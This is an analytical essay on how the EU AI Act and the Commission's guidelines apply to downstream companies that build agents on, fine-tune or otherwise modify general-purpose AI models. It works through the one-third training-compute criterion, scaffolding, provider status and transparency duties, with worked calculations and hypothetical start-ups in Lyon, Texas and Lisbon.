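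A smaller, cheaper version of the coding model with the same tools will probably qualify if its scores are lower and its safeguards are equally strong. It is harder for the version with the browser to qualify if the reference is the first release, which had no browser. Its benchmark scores may be identical, because the benchmarks do not use a browser, but the model can now look up targets and reach websites on its own. The developer would find it hard to argue that this known difference in tools could not foreseeably increase the risk of cyber-attacks. The third condition therefore makes up for a weakness in the second, because a light benchmark can miss the abilities that a new tool provides.

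If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer on a given risk, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk before release and does not have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer does not have to make the six-month update either. Nor does it have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

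The idea was already in the third draft, where Oliver and colleagues referred to "safe originator models", a name that suggests the new model descends from the reference. The final term is wider, and a signatory may choose another company's model as its reference if the signatory has all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights. Few companies will have such access to a competitor's closed model, but anyone can download the weights of an open one.

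One weakness of the route is that a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The other conditions reduce this problem, and so does progress in the field, because a new model can rely on such a reference only if it is hardly more capable than a model from early 2025. A reference can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, its model may stay on the market even though the comparison that justified its lighter treatment no longer holds.

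## A company builds an agent on another firm's model without training it

Suppose a start-up in Lyon rents a model through its provider's API and turns it into an office assistant. The start-up adds a web browser, a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes, and a memory that saves notes as text and shows them to the model later. It also writes a planning loop, a program that asks the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result and repeats until the task is finished. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers and never change.

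The start-up does not become the model's provider under the Commission's one-third criterion, because it has used no compute for training. It may have run the model many thousands of times to find the best version of its loop, but developers need not count compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. Even if that compute counted, it would be far below the threshold. If the original provider used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training, a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^25. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the start-up would have to process more than 80 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

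However, the criterion is only an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (paragraph 62 of the guidelines). Adding a browser and a planning loop might cause such a change without any training.

### How far scaffolding can raise performance

On some tasks, better software around a model can improve its performance as much as a great deal of further training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and generating training data. They estimated each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold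 for some.

A fivefold increase means extra training compute of four times the original amount, which is twelve times the Commission's threshold of one third. The comparison is rough, because each gain applies only to the tasks where researchers measured it, whereas more training usually improves a model broadly. Some of the techniques also involved a little fine-tuning, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and developers now train models to use tools, so the model a customer rents may already include part of the gain.

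The Commission bases its criterion on the expectation that a modification using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly. That may well be right, but a company that uses less compute, or none, could also change the model's performance significantly. If scaffolding counts as a modification, the criterion will miss some significant modifications.

### Whether scaffolding modifies the model

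The argument for counting such an agent as a modification of the model begins with paragraph 62, which lists the changes that matter and does not mention training. The one-third criterion is "indicative", and the European Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. A footnote describes fine-tuning as "one way" of modifying a model, so there must be others. Paragraph 66 states that modifications "typically" involve training on additional data, so some may not.

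In questions and answers from 2024, the European Commission also gave scaffolding as one way a model below the state of the art might come to pose systemic risk. Its more recent answer on agents, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates systemic-risk models under Annex XIII of the Act.

Some practitioners already use the word "modify" this broadly. *General Purpose AI Models and EU AI Act*, by the certification company DEKRA, lists retrieval-augmented generation among the common ways of modifying a model. In this technique, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions, so the model needs no training. However, DEKRA does not argue the legal point, and its list may only reflect loose industry usage.

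The case against treating this as modification is stronger. Paragraph 60 refers to companies that modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which treats modification and integration as different acts. The Lyon start-up has only integrated the model. Under recital 97 of the Act, adding further components turns a model into a system, and a browser or a planning loop is easily seen as such a component.

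The reasons behind the criterion also apply only to training. Paragraph 65 justifies requiring a copyright policy and a summary of training content on the assumption that the modifier has used a significant amount of data. For a modifier, these duties cover only the data used in the modification, so a start-up that has trained nothing would have to write both documents without any data to cover.

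In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission almost explicitly takes the narrow view. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original training compute. Read literally, this makes the one-third threshold the only test, which is hard to reconcile with the word "indicative" in the guidelines, but it shows how the Commission understands them.

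Much depends on what "the model's capabilities" means. If it means what the model can do on its own, a browser adds capabilities. But the Code requires the original provider to test its model with the tools and scaffolding that customers are likely to use (Appendix 3.2), and it treats the result as evidence of what the model can do. On that view, the start-up has brought out a capability the model already had. This fits the guidelines, which make a modifier responsible partly because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk. The original provider can easily foresee that customers will add an ordinary browser. The argument is weaker for a scaffold that no competent tester would have expected, which is where the broad reading is strongest.

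It would, however, impose heavy duties on the Lyon start-up. Under paragraph 70, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties as well, so the start-up would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against theft, even though the start-up holds no copy of the weights. Many other companies that build agents on leading models would be in the same position, but the Commission expects few modifiers to become providers at present.

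Freshfields, a law firm, suggests drawing the line instead by the technical and organisational effort behind a modification, or by whether it changes the specifications in the model's documentation. These tests could give opposite answers for an elaborate agent, because a large team might spend a year building the scaffold without changing any of the model's specifications. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing a model's capability profile or its individual answers before and after an alteration. Running the same comparison with and without a scaffold would show how large the difference was, but someone would still have to decide whether it was a difference in the model or in the system.

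The narrow reading is better, and a start-up can reasonably rely on it for now. But the Commission says its approach to modifications may change with technology and the market, and it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

### When the model's developer has excluded the EU

A company can become a model's provider without changing the model. Paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines cover companies that build someone else's model into a system. Whether such a company becomes the model's provider depends on where it obtained the model and on what terms.

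Because the Lyon start-up rents its model in the Union, the model's developer has placed the model on the Union market under paragraph 57 and is its provider. The start-up is responsible for the system.

Suppose instead that a start-up in Texas obtains a model in the United States, builds an agent on it and sells the agent in Germany. Under paragraph 58, the model reaches the Union market when the agent does, even if the model's developer has never offered it there. The developer is still the model's provider, although the start-up decided to sell in Europe.

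Under the exception in paragraph 59, the start-up becomes the model's provider if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the start-up sells its agent there anyway. The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. Otherwise a developer could exclude its model from the Union market in name only, while its customers brought it there.

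For the start-up, this can be worse than becoming a provider by fine-tuning. A company that modifies a model has to document only its modification, but one that has modified nothing would owe the full set of duties for a model that someone else trained, including technical documentation and a summary of the training content. It would also need a representative in the Union if it is based elsewhere. If the model has systemic risk, the heavier duties apply too. Few companies that rent a model could meet these duties without the developer's help, and a developer that has excluded the EU has little reason to give it.

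It can be hard to tell whether a developer has excluded the EU, as with Meta's Llama 4. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both are multimodal, meaning they can process images as well as text. Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence, withholds the licence rights to multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. But the restriction does not apply to end users of a product or service that contains such a model.

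The Texan start-up can therefore build its agent on Llama 4 and sell it to Germans without breaching this clause. Since Meta's terms allow products that reach European users, they do not exclude integrating the model into systems for the Union market. Meta probably remains the provider of the model inside the agent.

The Lyon start-up's position is less clear, because it would have no licence to use Llama 4 at all. Paragraph 59 requires the developer to exclude a market, whereas Meta has excluded a group of licensees and left the market open to others. The better view is therefore that Meta's terms are not a clear and unequivocal exclusion, so the start-up would be in breach of the licence but would not have a model provider's duties under the Act. One could argue, however, that Meta has excluded the EU as far as European companies are concerned, so that a European company which ignores the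 clause becomes the provider.

Who counts as the provider also affects the deadline. If Meta placed Llama 4 on the Union market before 2 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. A start-up that became the provider by launching an agent in 2026 would probably have to comply from the first day.

### What the start-up owes for its agent

The company is usually a downstream provider, with duties only for its own system. It has these duties whether or not the model provider complies with the Act. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the model provider's compliance work "does not cover the downstream company's agent". The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models sufficient. An agent will usually count as a system because it has an interface.

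The Act forbids certain practices for every AI system, including harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to the Commission, a company may have to build safeguards into its agent to prevent such practices where they are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Article 50 adds transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines on these duties expressly cover agents that communicate directly with people, according to InfoCom's summary, *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026). The system must tell people from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably informed and attentive user. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly.

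The office assistant's own users will know that they are dealing with an AI. But if it negotiates a delivery date with a supplier in writing, the person replying may not know, so the start-up should build a notice into the first message. The duty to inform people does not apply while the agent works in the background or exchanges data only with other machines.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Source code, spelling corrections and grammar corrections are exempt, so the assistant's reports need a mark but its programs do not. Systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

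The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. If the start-up sells its agent for ranking job applicants, the agent falls under the employment category in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from December 2027 the start-up will need a risk management system, logs, suitable data, human oversight and instructions for its customers, and will have to register the system in an EU database. It will also need written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and technical help it requires.

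Under Article 25, a customer that turns a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. Suppose the start-up sells a general office assistant, and a recruitment agency sets it up to rank applicants. The agency becomes the provider, and the start-up must cooperate with it and supply the necessary information, unless the start-up has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Start-ups that sell general agents therefore have good reason to include this prohibition in their terms.

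National authorities will supervise the start-up's system in most cases. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, so it would be responsible if the model's provider sold the same agent itself.

Because these duties depend on use, they may not cover a general increase in capability. For example, the start-up might build an agent that finds security flaws in software so that companies can repair them. Its scaffold might make the model much better at attacking computers, but security testing is not in itself a high-risk use. The start-up would have to respect the prohibitions and tell people when they are talking to a machine, but it would not have to measure how much its scaffold could help an attacker. Only the model's provider has to assess that risk,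 and only if the model has systemic risk, but the provider may never have seen the scaffold.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their actions across other systems. They are concerned with the new risks that arise when several agents interact. The same argument applies to the security agent, since the start-up that wrote the scaffold knows best what it does. But this shift would impose new duties on small companies that may be unable to test for large-scale cyber-attacks.

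### What the model's provider owes the start-up

The model's provider must offer the start-up the documentation required by Article 53(1)(b) without waiting for a request, and keep it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission lists the main contents:

- the tasks the provider intends the model for, and its acceptable use policy;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the types and formats of input and output;
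- instructions for integration, including the infrastructure and tools it requires;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected and prepared them.

This would tell the Lyon start-up how to connect its browser and whether the provider allows the intended use, but not necessarily how the model behaves once it has a browser. The list does not mention evaluation results, which belong to the separate documentation for the AI Office, and the start-up has no general right to see the Model Report. The start-up can argue that it needs some test results to understand the model's limitations, particularly if the provider found that web pages with hidden instructions could easily mislead the model. The general wording of Article 53(1)(b) supports that argument, but no specific item on the list does.

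Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply this documentation if they meet the conditions for the exemption. A start-up that builds on such a model has to rely on what the provider has published and on its own tests.

Article 53(1)(b) does not require the start-up, in return, to tell the model's provider what tools it has added or how much better the model performs with them. A provider that sells access through an API can learn some of this from the requests it receives, or require disclosure in the contract. If the start-up runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the provider may learn of the agent only when the start-up advertises it.

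## A company fine-tunes a model: the one-third criterion

Suppose a software company in Lisbon downloads a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of Portuguese court decisions, and sells access to the result under its own name. Unlike the start-up in Lyon, it has changed the model's weights, so it is a downstream modifier. It is also the provider of the modified model, with duties under Chapter V, if the change is large enough.

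### The test and the indicator

Recital 97 of the Act recognises that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. It concluded that not every modification has to make the modifier a provider, so paragraph 62 of its guidelines requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

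Paragraph 63 adds the indicator. The modifier is considered a provider if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3,

where C is training compute in FLOP. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it either, paragraph 64 replaces the right-hand side with a fixed number. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not.

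The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and gives three reasons in paragraph 65 why the modifier should then have a provider's duties:

- authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed, which justifies the duty to write documentation;
- the modifier has probably used a significant amount of data, which justifies the copyright policy and the public summary of training content;
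- if the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk, which justifies giving the modifier the heavier duties too.

Paragraph 66 explains why the threshold is relative to the original model. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute if the model has more parameters. With a single fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model would become a provider after training on much less data than one modifying a small model. The Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of how many parameters they have, and to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

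The criterion is only an indicator, so a company below one third could still be a provider if it has changed the model significantly in some other way. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines this way, although the Commission's questions and answers treat one third as the only test. A company above one third could presumably argue that it is not a provider, for example if it trained on more of the same kind of text and the model hardly improved. The guidelines contain no procedure for such an argument and no example of a significant change. The Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) criticises this lack of specificity.

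### What a third means in training data

For ordinary fine-tuning, a company can apply the criterion without calculating any FLOP. In the annex's approximation, 6 × P × D, the number of parameters P is the same for the original training and the modification if the company updates all of them. With D for the original number of tokens and d for the number in the modification, the ratio is

(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D.

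The company therefore exceeds the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

If the original developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is one third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the compute needed to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. The Lisbon company trained on one billion tokens and used 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute. It would have to train on 5,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. On one Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, the company's fine-tuning takes about 27 hours, whereas training on 5 trillion tokens would take about 135,000 hours.

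Many companies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only small additional matrices. The computer still has to run the whole model forwards and pass the error signal back through it, but it saves about a third of the operations by not calculating an adjustment for each original parameter. Because each token takes less computation, a company using LoRA would reach the threshold only at about half the number of tokens used in the original training, or 7.5 trillion in this example.

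Each pass over the same data counts towards the token total. The Commission's Model G was trained on 61 billion tokens in 164 passes, which the annex counts as about 10 trillion tokens. A company could cross the 5-trillion-token threshold by repeating the same 61 billion tokens 82 times. It would then need a copyright policy and a summary for a fairly small data set, although the Commission based these duties on the expectation that such a modifier would have used a lot of data.

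The relative threshold treats models of different sizes equally, but not models trained on different amounts of data. If the original developer had trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on only 2 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 670 billion tokens. A company that adds a trillion tokens would be a provider if it started from this model, but not if it started from the one trained on 15 trillion. The difference may be justified, because a trillion tokens could well change a lightly trained model more, but the Commission does not discuss this.

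### When nobody knows the original figure, and the draft of April 2025

The fixed numbers in paragraph 64 can lower the threshold considerably. If the Lisbon company neither knew nor could estimate how much compute went into its model, its threshold would fall from 2.4 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or from 5 trillion to about 0.7 trillion tokens. For a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 50, from 1.7 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

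If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission in effect assumes that the original is the smallest model that would normally be in its class. This prevents the modifier from escaping the duties by pleading ignorance. But the modifier bears the consequences if the original developer keeps the figure secret. The developer does not have to publish it or give it to companies that build on its model. According to the Commission, computational resources belong in the documentation for the AI Office, not in the separate documentation for those companies.

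A modifier can often avoid the lower threshold by estimating the original model's training compute. If the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, a single multiplication is enough. If it has published only the number of parameters, the modifier has to infer the amount of data from comparable models. The figures may remain uncertain even for well-known models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

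Providers may report estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and a modifier needs two of them, one for the original model and one for its own modification. If it overestimates the original by 30% of the reported figure and underestimates its modification by the same margin, a calculated share of 18% could really be 33%. A cautious company should therefore check its numbers more closely well before the calculated share reaches a third.

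Some summaries of the rule could also mislead companies. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a third of 10^23 and a third of 10^25 directly under the general criterion, so they look like the normal thresholds. A company that relied on them would think it had become a provider after 0.7 trillion tokens, when its real threshold was 5 trillion.

An earlier version of the rule relied entirely on fixed numbers like these. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed to presume that a modifier was a provider if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model. That threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, so the limit for modifiers was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For systemic-risk models, the limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

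The table compares the rules for two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens and below the systemic-risk threshold. It shows how many tokens a company could use for full fine-tuning before becoming a provider.

| | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| April 2025 draft | 69 billion tokens | 7.9 billion tokens |
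| Final guidelines, original compute known | 5 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Final guidelines, original compute unknown | 690 billion tokens | 79 billion tokens |

Under the draft, a company that adapted the larger model to a new language could have become a provider after 7.9 billion tokens. The final rule is far more lenient and treats both models alike, but only if the modifier knows or can estimate the original compute. Otherwise, large models are again at a disadvantage, and the Commission's argument for equal treatment in paragraph 66 no longer holds.

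Two other changes helped companies. The Commission raised the general threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP because several of its example models came from universities and non-profit research groups, which it considered unrepresentative. It also dropped a proposal to apply the same fixed thresholds to a provider's own later training. Under the draft, a provider whose further training exceeded those thresholds could have created a "distinct model" with separate documentation. A provider can now add 40% to the original compute and still have the same model, while an outsider who does the same becomes the provider of a new one.

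### Fine-tuning through an API

If the Lisbon company had fine-tuned a closed model through an API, the provider would have run the training and kept the new weights. Under footnote 12 of the guidelines, the Commission decides case by case whether the company or the provider has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

With most services of this kind, that factor suggests that the provider is the modifier, because it stores the modified weights, can test or delete them, and can refuse a job, whereas the customer can only send requests to the finished model. If the provider is the modifier, the training is part of its existing model's lifecycle. The training then doesn't create a new model, however much compute the customer pays for, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date.

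The Act's definition of a provider supports the opposite view, because it includes a company that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. A customer that chooses the data and the aim, pays for the training and sells the result under its own brand looks much like one. Training that the customer ordered is also hard to describe as done on behalf of the original provider.

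*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses control over the weights as one possible criterion for regulating companies that modify models. It notes that this criterion would exclude modifications made through an API, but that the original developer is usually better placed to reduce the risks of such modifications. This is a good practical reason for the Commission to treat the provider as the modifier in the normal case. It is less clear who the modifier is if the customer can download the small matrices produced by LoRA while the provider keeps the original weights, because each then controls part of the modified model.

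If the customer counts as the modifier, it will have trouble applying the criterion. It knows how many tokens it has uploaded, but probably not how many parameters the model has or how much data the provider used for the original training. It therefore cannot calculate its own compute or the original model's, and paragraph 64 gives a substitute only for the original's. The provider knows both numbers and could tell its customers whether they are near a third. It could also set a limit on each job. Williams and colleagues suggest, as one possible duty for original developers, that they prevent fine-tuning above a level such as 10% of the original compute, or carry out additional checks if they allow it.

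The question has little effect on a customer whose fine-tuning job uses one billion tokens, because the customer would be far below the threshold anyway. It matters more to the provider of a systemic-risk model, which has to assess the modified versions if they count as part of its own model.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and merging

Comparing token counts works for fine-tuning on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material. It generates several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more.

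The Commission's rules on compute do not mention the compute used to write these answers. For a systemic-risk model it probably counts, because the cumulative total includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even if the developer later discards the data. For other models, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A narrow reading of that phrase excludes the compute used to write the answers, but a broader one includes it for at least the answers used in training, because the update could not have happened without them.

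If the company trains once on everything the model writes, the broader reading raises the count from six to eight operations per parameter and token. If the model writes ten equally long answers and the company trains on only one, counting all ten would raise it to 26. Even so, a typical project would stay below the threshold. Suppose the Lisbon company gives its model 100,000 legal problems, has it write 64 answers of 4,000 tokens to each, and trains on all of them. On the broader reading, this takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the original training compute.

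In distillation, a company trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the student is an existing model, this is a form of fine-tuning, and the student is the original model for the purposes of the criterion. The compute used to train the teacher does not count, even though the student may gain much of its new ability from a teacher that took thousands of times more compute to train. Generating one billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly three times what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter student on them, but both figures are tiny compared with 2.4 × 10^23.

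If the company instead starts with a new student model with random weights, it has not modified anyone's weights, and the better view is that it has developed its own model. If the student is a general-purpose model, the company is then an ordinary provider, and its duties cover the entire model. A company that wanted lighter duties could therefore have a reason to start from someone else's weights.

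The criterion is harder to apply to merging. A company can average the weights of two models with almost no compute, but the Commission includes the compute used to train all the merged models in the cumulative compute of the result. If the company merges two unrelated models of the same size and treats one as the original, the other could count as a modification equal to 100% of the original compute. The company would then be a provider without having trained anything. But the rule on merging appears only in the part of the annex on cumulative compute, which is used to identify and measure systemic-risk models. For a model without systemic risk, a company can argue that merging involves no training and so leaves it below the threshold.

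Companies often merge several fine-tuned versions of the same model. Counting the shared pre-training once for each version would make little sense, although the Commission does not address the point. If the pre-training is counted only once, the modification consists of the fine-tuning, which usually takes little compute.

Other changes need no training. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, so the model runs on cheaper hardware but usually performs slightly worse. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a change that cannot be measured in compute. A company that only quantises a model could be its provider only under the general test of a significant change, which quantisation will rarely meet.

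### Several modifications in a row

If the Lisbon company trains its model in four stages, each with 10% of the original compute, it has used 40% in total. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not say whether such stages add up. It relates the question to the Commission's emphasis on a model's lifecycle and cumulative compute, which suggests that they should. Adding them up would also prevent a company from avoiding the criterion by dividing one training run into four. If a model keeps learning from its users while in operation, there may be no separate modifications to count.

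The one-third criterion is harder to apply when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose company A trains the 8-billion-parameter model with another 30% of its original compute and publishes the result. Company B then trains A's version with the same amount of compute, and company C does the same with B's. Each company uses 4.5 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold of 5 trillion. The last version has been trained on 13.5 trillion new tokens, almost as many as the original developer used, but no company has crossed the threshold.

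The wording supports this result. Paragraph 63 refers to the compute used for "the modification", and paragraph 60 defines a downstream actor by contrast with the original provider. Since A and B never became providers, the original model is still the one everyone started from, and each company compares its own contribution with that model. If "original model" meant the version each company received, C's threshold would be even higher, because it could include the compute A and B had added.

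As a result, nobody has to document the 13.5 trillion tokens or publish a summary of them. A company that builds a product on C's version may receive documentation only for the first model, and that documentation will describe the version it is using poorly. This defeats the purpose of the duties, so a court or the Commission might prefer to add the contributions together. B would then be a provider at 60%. But B would be a provider partly because of training it did not do, and Chapter V gives it no right to demand information about that training from A.

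Under the general test in paragraph 62, the Commission could still find that C's version differs significantly from the original. But it would have to explain why C rather than B should answer for a change that all three made. A single count would be easier to justify if the companies were acting together, for instance as subsidiaries carrying out one plan. Williams and colleagues describe a similar danger, that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it may not do itself. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the process.

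They also point to EU food law, which requires businesses to know who they bought a product from and who they supplied it to. If modifiers had to keep such records, C could at least find out how much training its model had already received. The Act does not require a company that is not a provider to keep them.

### What a modifier above the threshold owes

Suppose the Lisbon company decides to build a broad model for Portuguese and trains on 6 trillion tokens instead of one billion. It has used 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, and becomes the provider of the modified model when it places that model on the market. Recital 109 of the Act and paragraph 68 of the guidelines limit its duties to the modification. It must:

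- document what it changed, including the new training data, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on its model the corresponding information;
- adopt a copyright policy for the data it used in the modification;
- publish a summary of that data.

The modifier does not have to describe the 15 trillion tokens the original developer used. Under paragraph 69, Article 54 also applies, so a modifier from outside the Union would need a representative there.

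The Act presents the documentation as an addition to what the original provider has already written. But if the original developer released the model under a free and open-source licence and qualifies for the exemption, it did not have to write any documentation. The Lisbon company may then have nothing to add to, and its customers would learn in detail about 6 trillion tokens and perhaps very little about the other 15 trillion.

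Aviation law is stricter. Williams and colleagues describe the supplemental type certificate, which a company needs before it modifies a certified aircraft. The company must show that the new part is safe and how the change affects the aircraft's design as a whole. Under the AI Act, an ordinary modifier only has to describe what it has done, and has no comparable duty to test how its training affects the whole model.

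The modifier has no duties as a model provider if the result is no longer a general-purpose model. If the Lisbon company trained the model so heavily on one task that the model could do nothing else competently, the company would fall outside Chapter V despite having crossed the threshold. The AI Office's draft stated this exception explicitly. The final guidelines do not repeat it in the section on modifiers, but it still follows from the definition in Article 3(63).

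A company below the threshold must still comply with other laws. Court decisions often contain names and other personal details, so EU data protection law applies even to the first, small fine-tune. The company may also have duties for the system it sells. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that changes to a system or its use can move it into a higher risk class, for example when it is used in a high-risk area it was not designed for. A system that helps judges interpret the law is high-risk regardless of whether its supplier fine-tuned the model.

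### Measuring compute or measuring behaviour

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Its main advantage is that companies can estimate it fairly easily before they begin. The Lisbon company can see from its budget that it will stay below the threshold, without hiring anyone to test the model. In its draft, the AI Office considered compute the best measure for legal certainty and thought benchmarks were still too immature to be reliable criteria.

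A high threshold also spares small companies. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating everyone who modifies a model could discourage start-ups and leave authorities with too many companies to supervise. They also found surprisingly few verifiable examples of modified models causing real harm, although they think this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

They propose four standards for such a criterion: it should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game, and not too inclusive. Compute is easy to measure, and a one-third threshold is not too inclusive. But a company can game the threshold by stopping just below it or restructuring its training to use less compute. Compute is also an imperfect proxy for risk, because a small amount of fine-tuning can increase the risk, especially when it removes a model's safeguards. Some of the techniques that Davidson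 and colleagues reviewed also improved capabilities substantially with fine-tuning that cost less than 1% of the original training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, propose measuring the change in behaviour itself. They would test the original and the modified model for their level of ability in four cognitive domains and add up the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|.

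They chose this sum partly because it can handle successive modifications. Suppose company A raises a model's level by one in the first domain, company B then raises it by one in the second, and company C raises it by one more in the first. The total distance from the original is three, whereas counting only the largest change in any domain would give two. If C instead reversed A's change, the distance would fall to one, even though the compute spent on the model would still rise. The sum measures how far the final version is from the original, but it doesn't determine which of the three companies should answer for that version.

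Their other method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models that are both usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose both models answer 80% of questions correctly and each question has four options. If their answers were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. κ would be 1 if they always gave the same answer and 0 if they agreed no more often than independent models would.

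The two methods can lead to different conclusions. After fine-tuning, a model may give different answers but get the same scores, or it may improve greatly on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability levels because these show broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. But neither method is designed to show whether a model has become more willing to help with something dangerous. They suggest adding such tendencies to the profile and leave the details to future work.

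Behavioural tests also have practical disadvantages. The company learns the result only after it has paid for the training, and a small company may not be able to afford the tests. Someone must also decide how large a distance is significant. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they regard this as a policy question. The Commission had information about this alternative, since the work behind the collection that includes this study informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025).

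The study also suggests a way to test whether compute is a good enough substitute for measuring changes in ability. Researchers would apply a common method, such as LoRA, to several models with different amounts of compute and data, and measure how the models' abilities change. If compute predicted the change well, they could derive a threshold from the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that one number would suit every method, because some methods change a model more efficiently than others and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. The Commission cites no such experiments in support of the one-third threshold.

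The authors also doubt that developers will soon be able to use the amount of fine-tuning to predict how far a model's behaviour can change. This weakens the Commission's third reason. If an original provider cannot foresee how a modification above one third will affect the systemic risk, it may not be able to foresee the effect of many smaller ones either.

Before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues proposed regulating a modifier only if the original model was already subject to the rules. The modifier would then have duties if it had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks relevant to high-risk areas, or the use of a lot of compute. Such a modifier would have to register with the authorities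 and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

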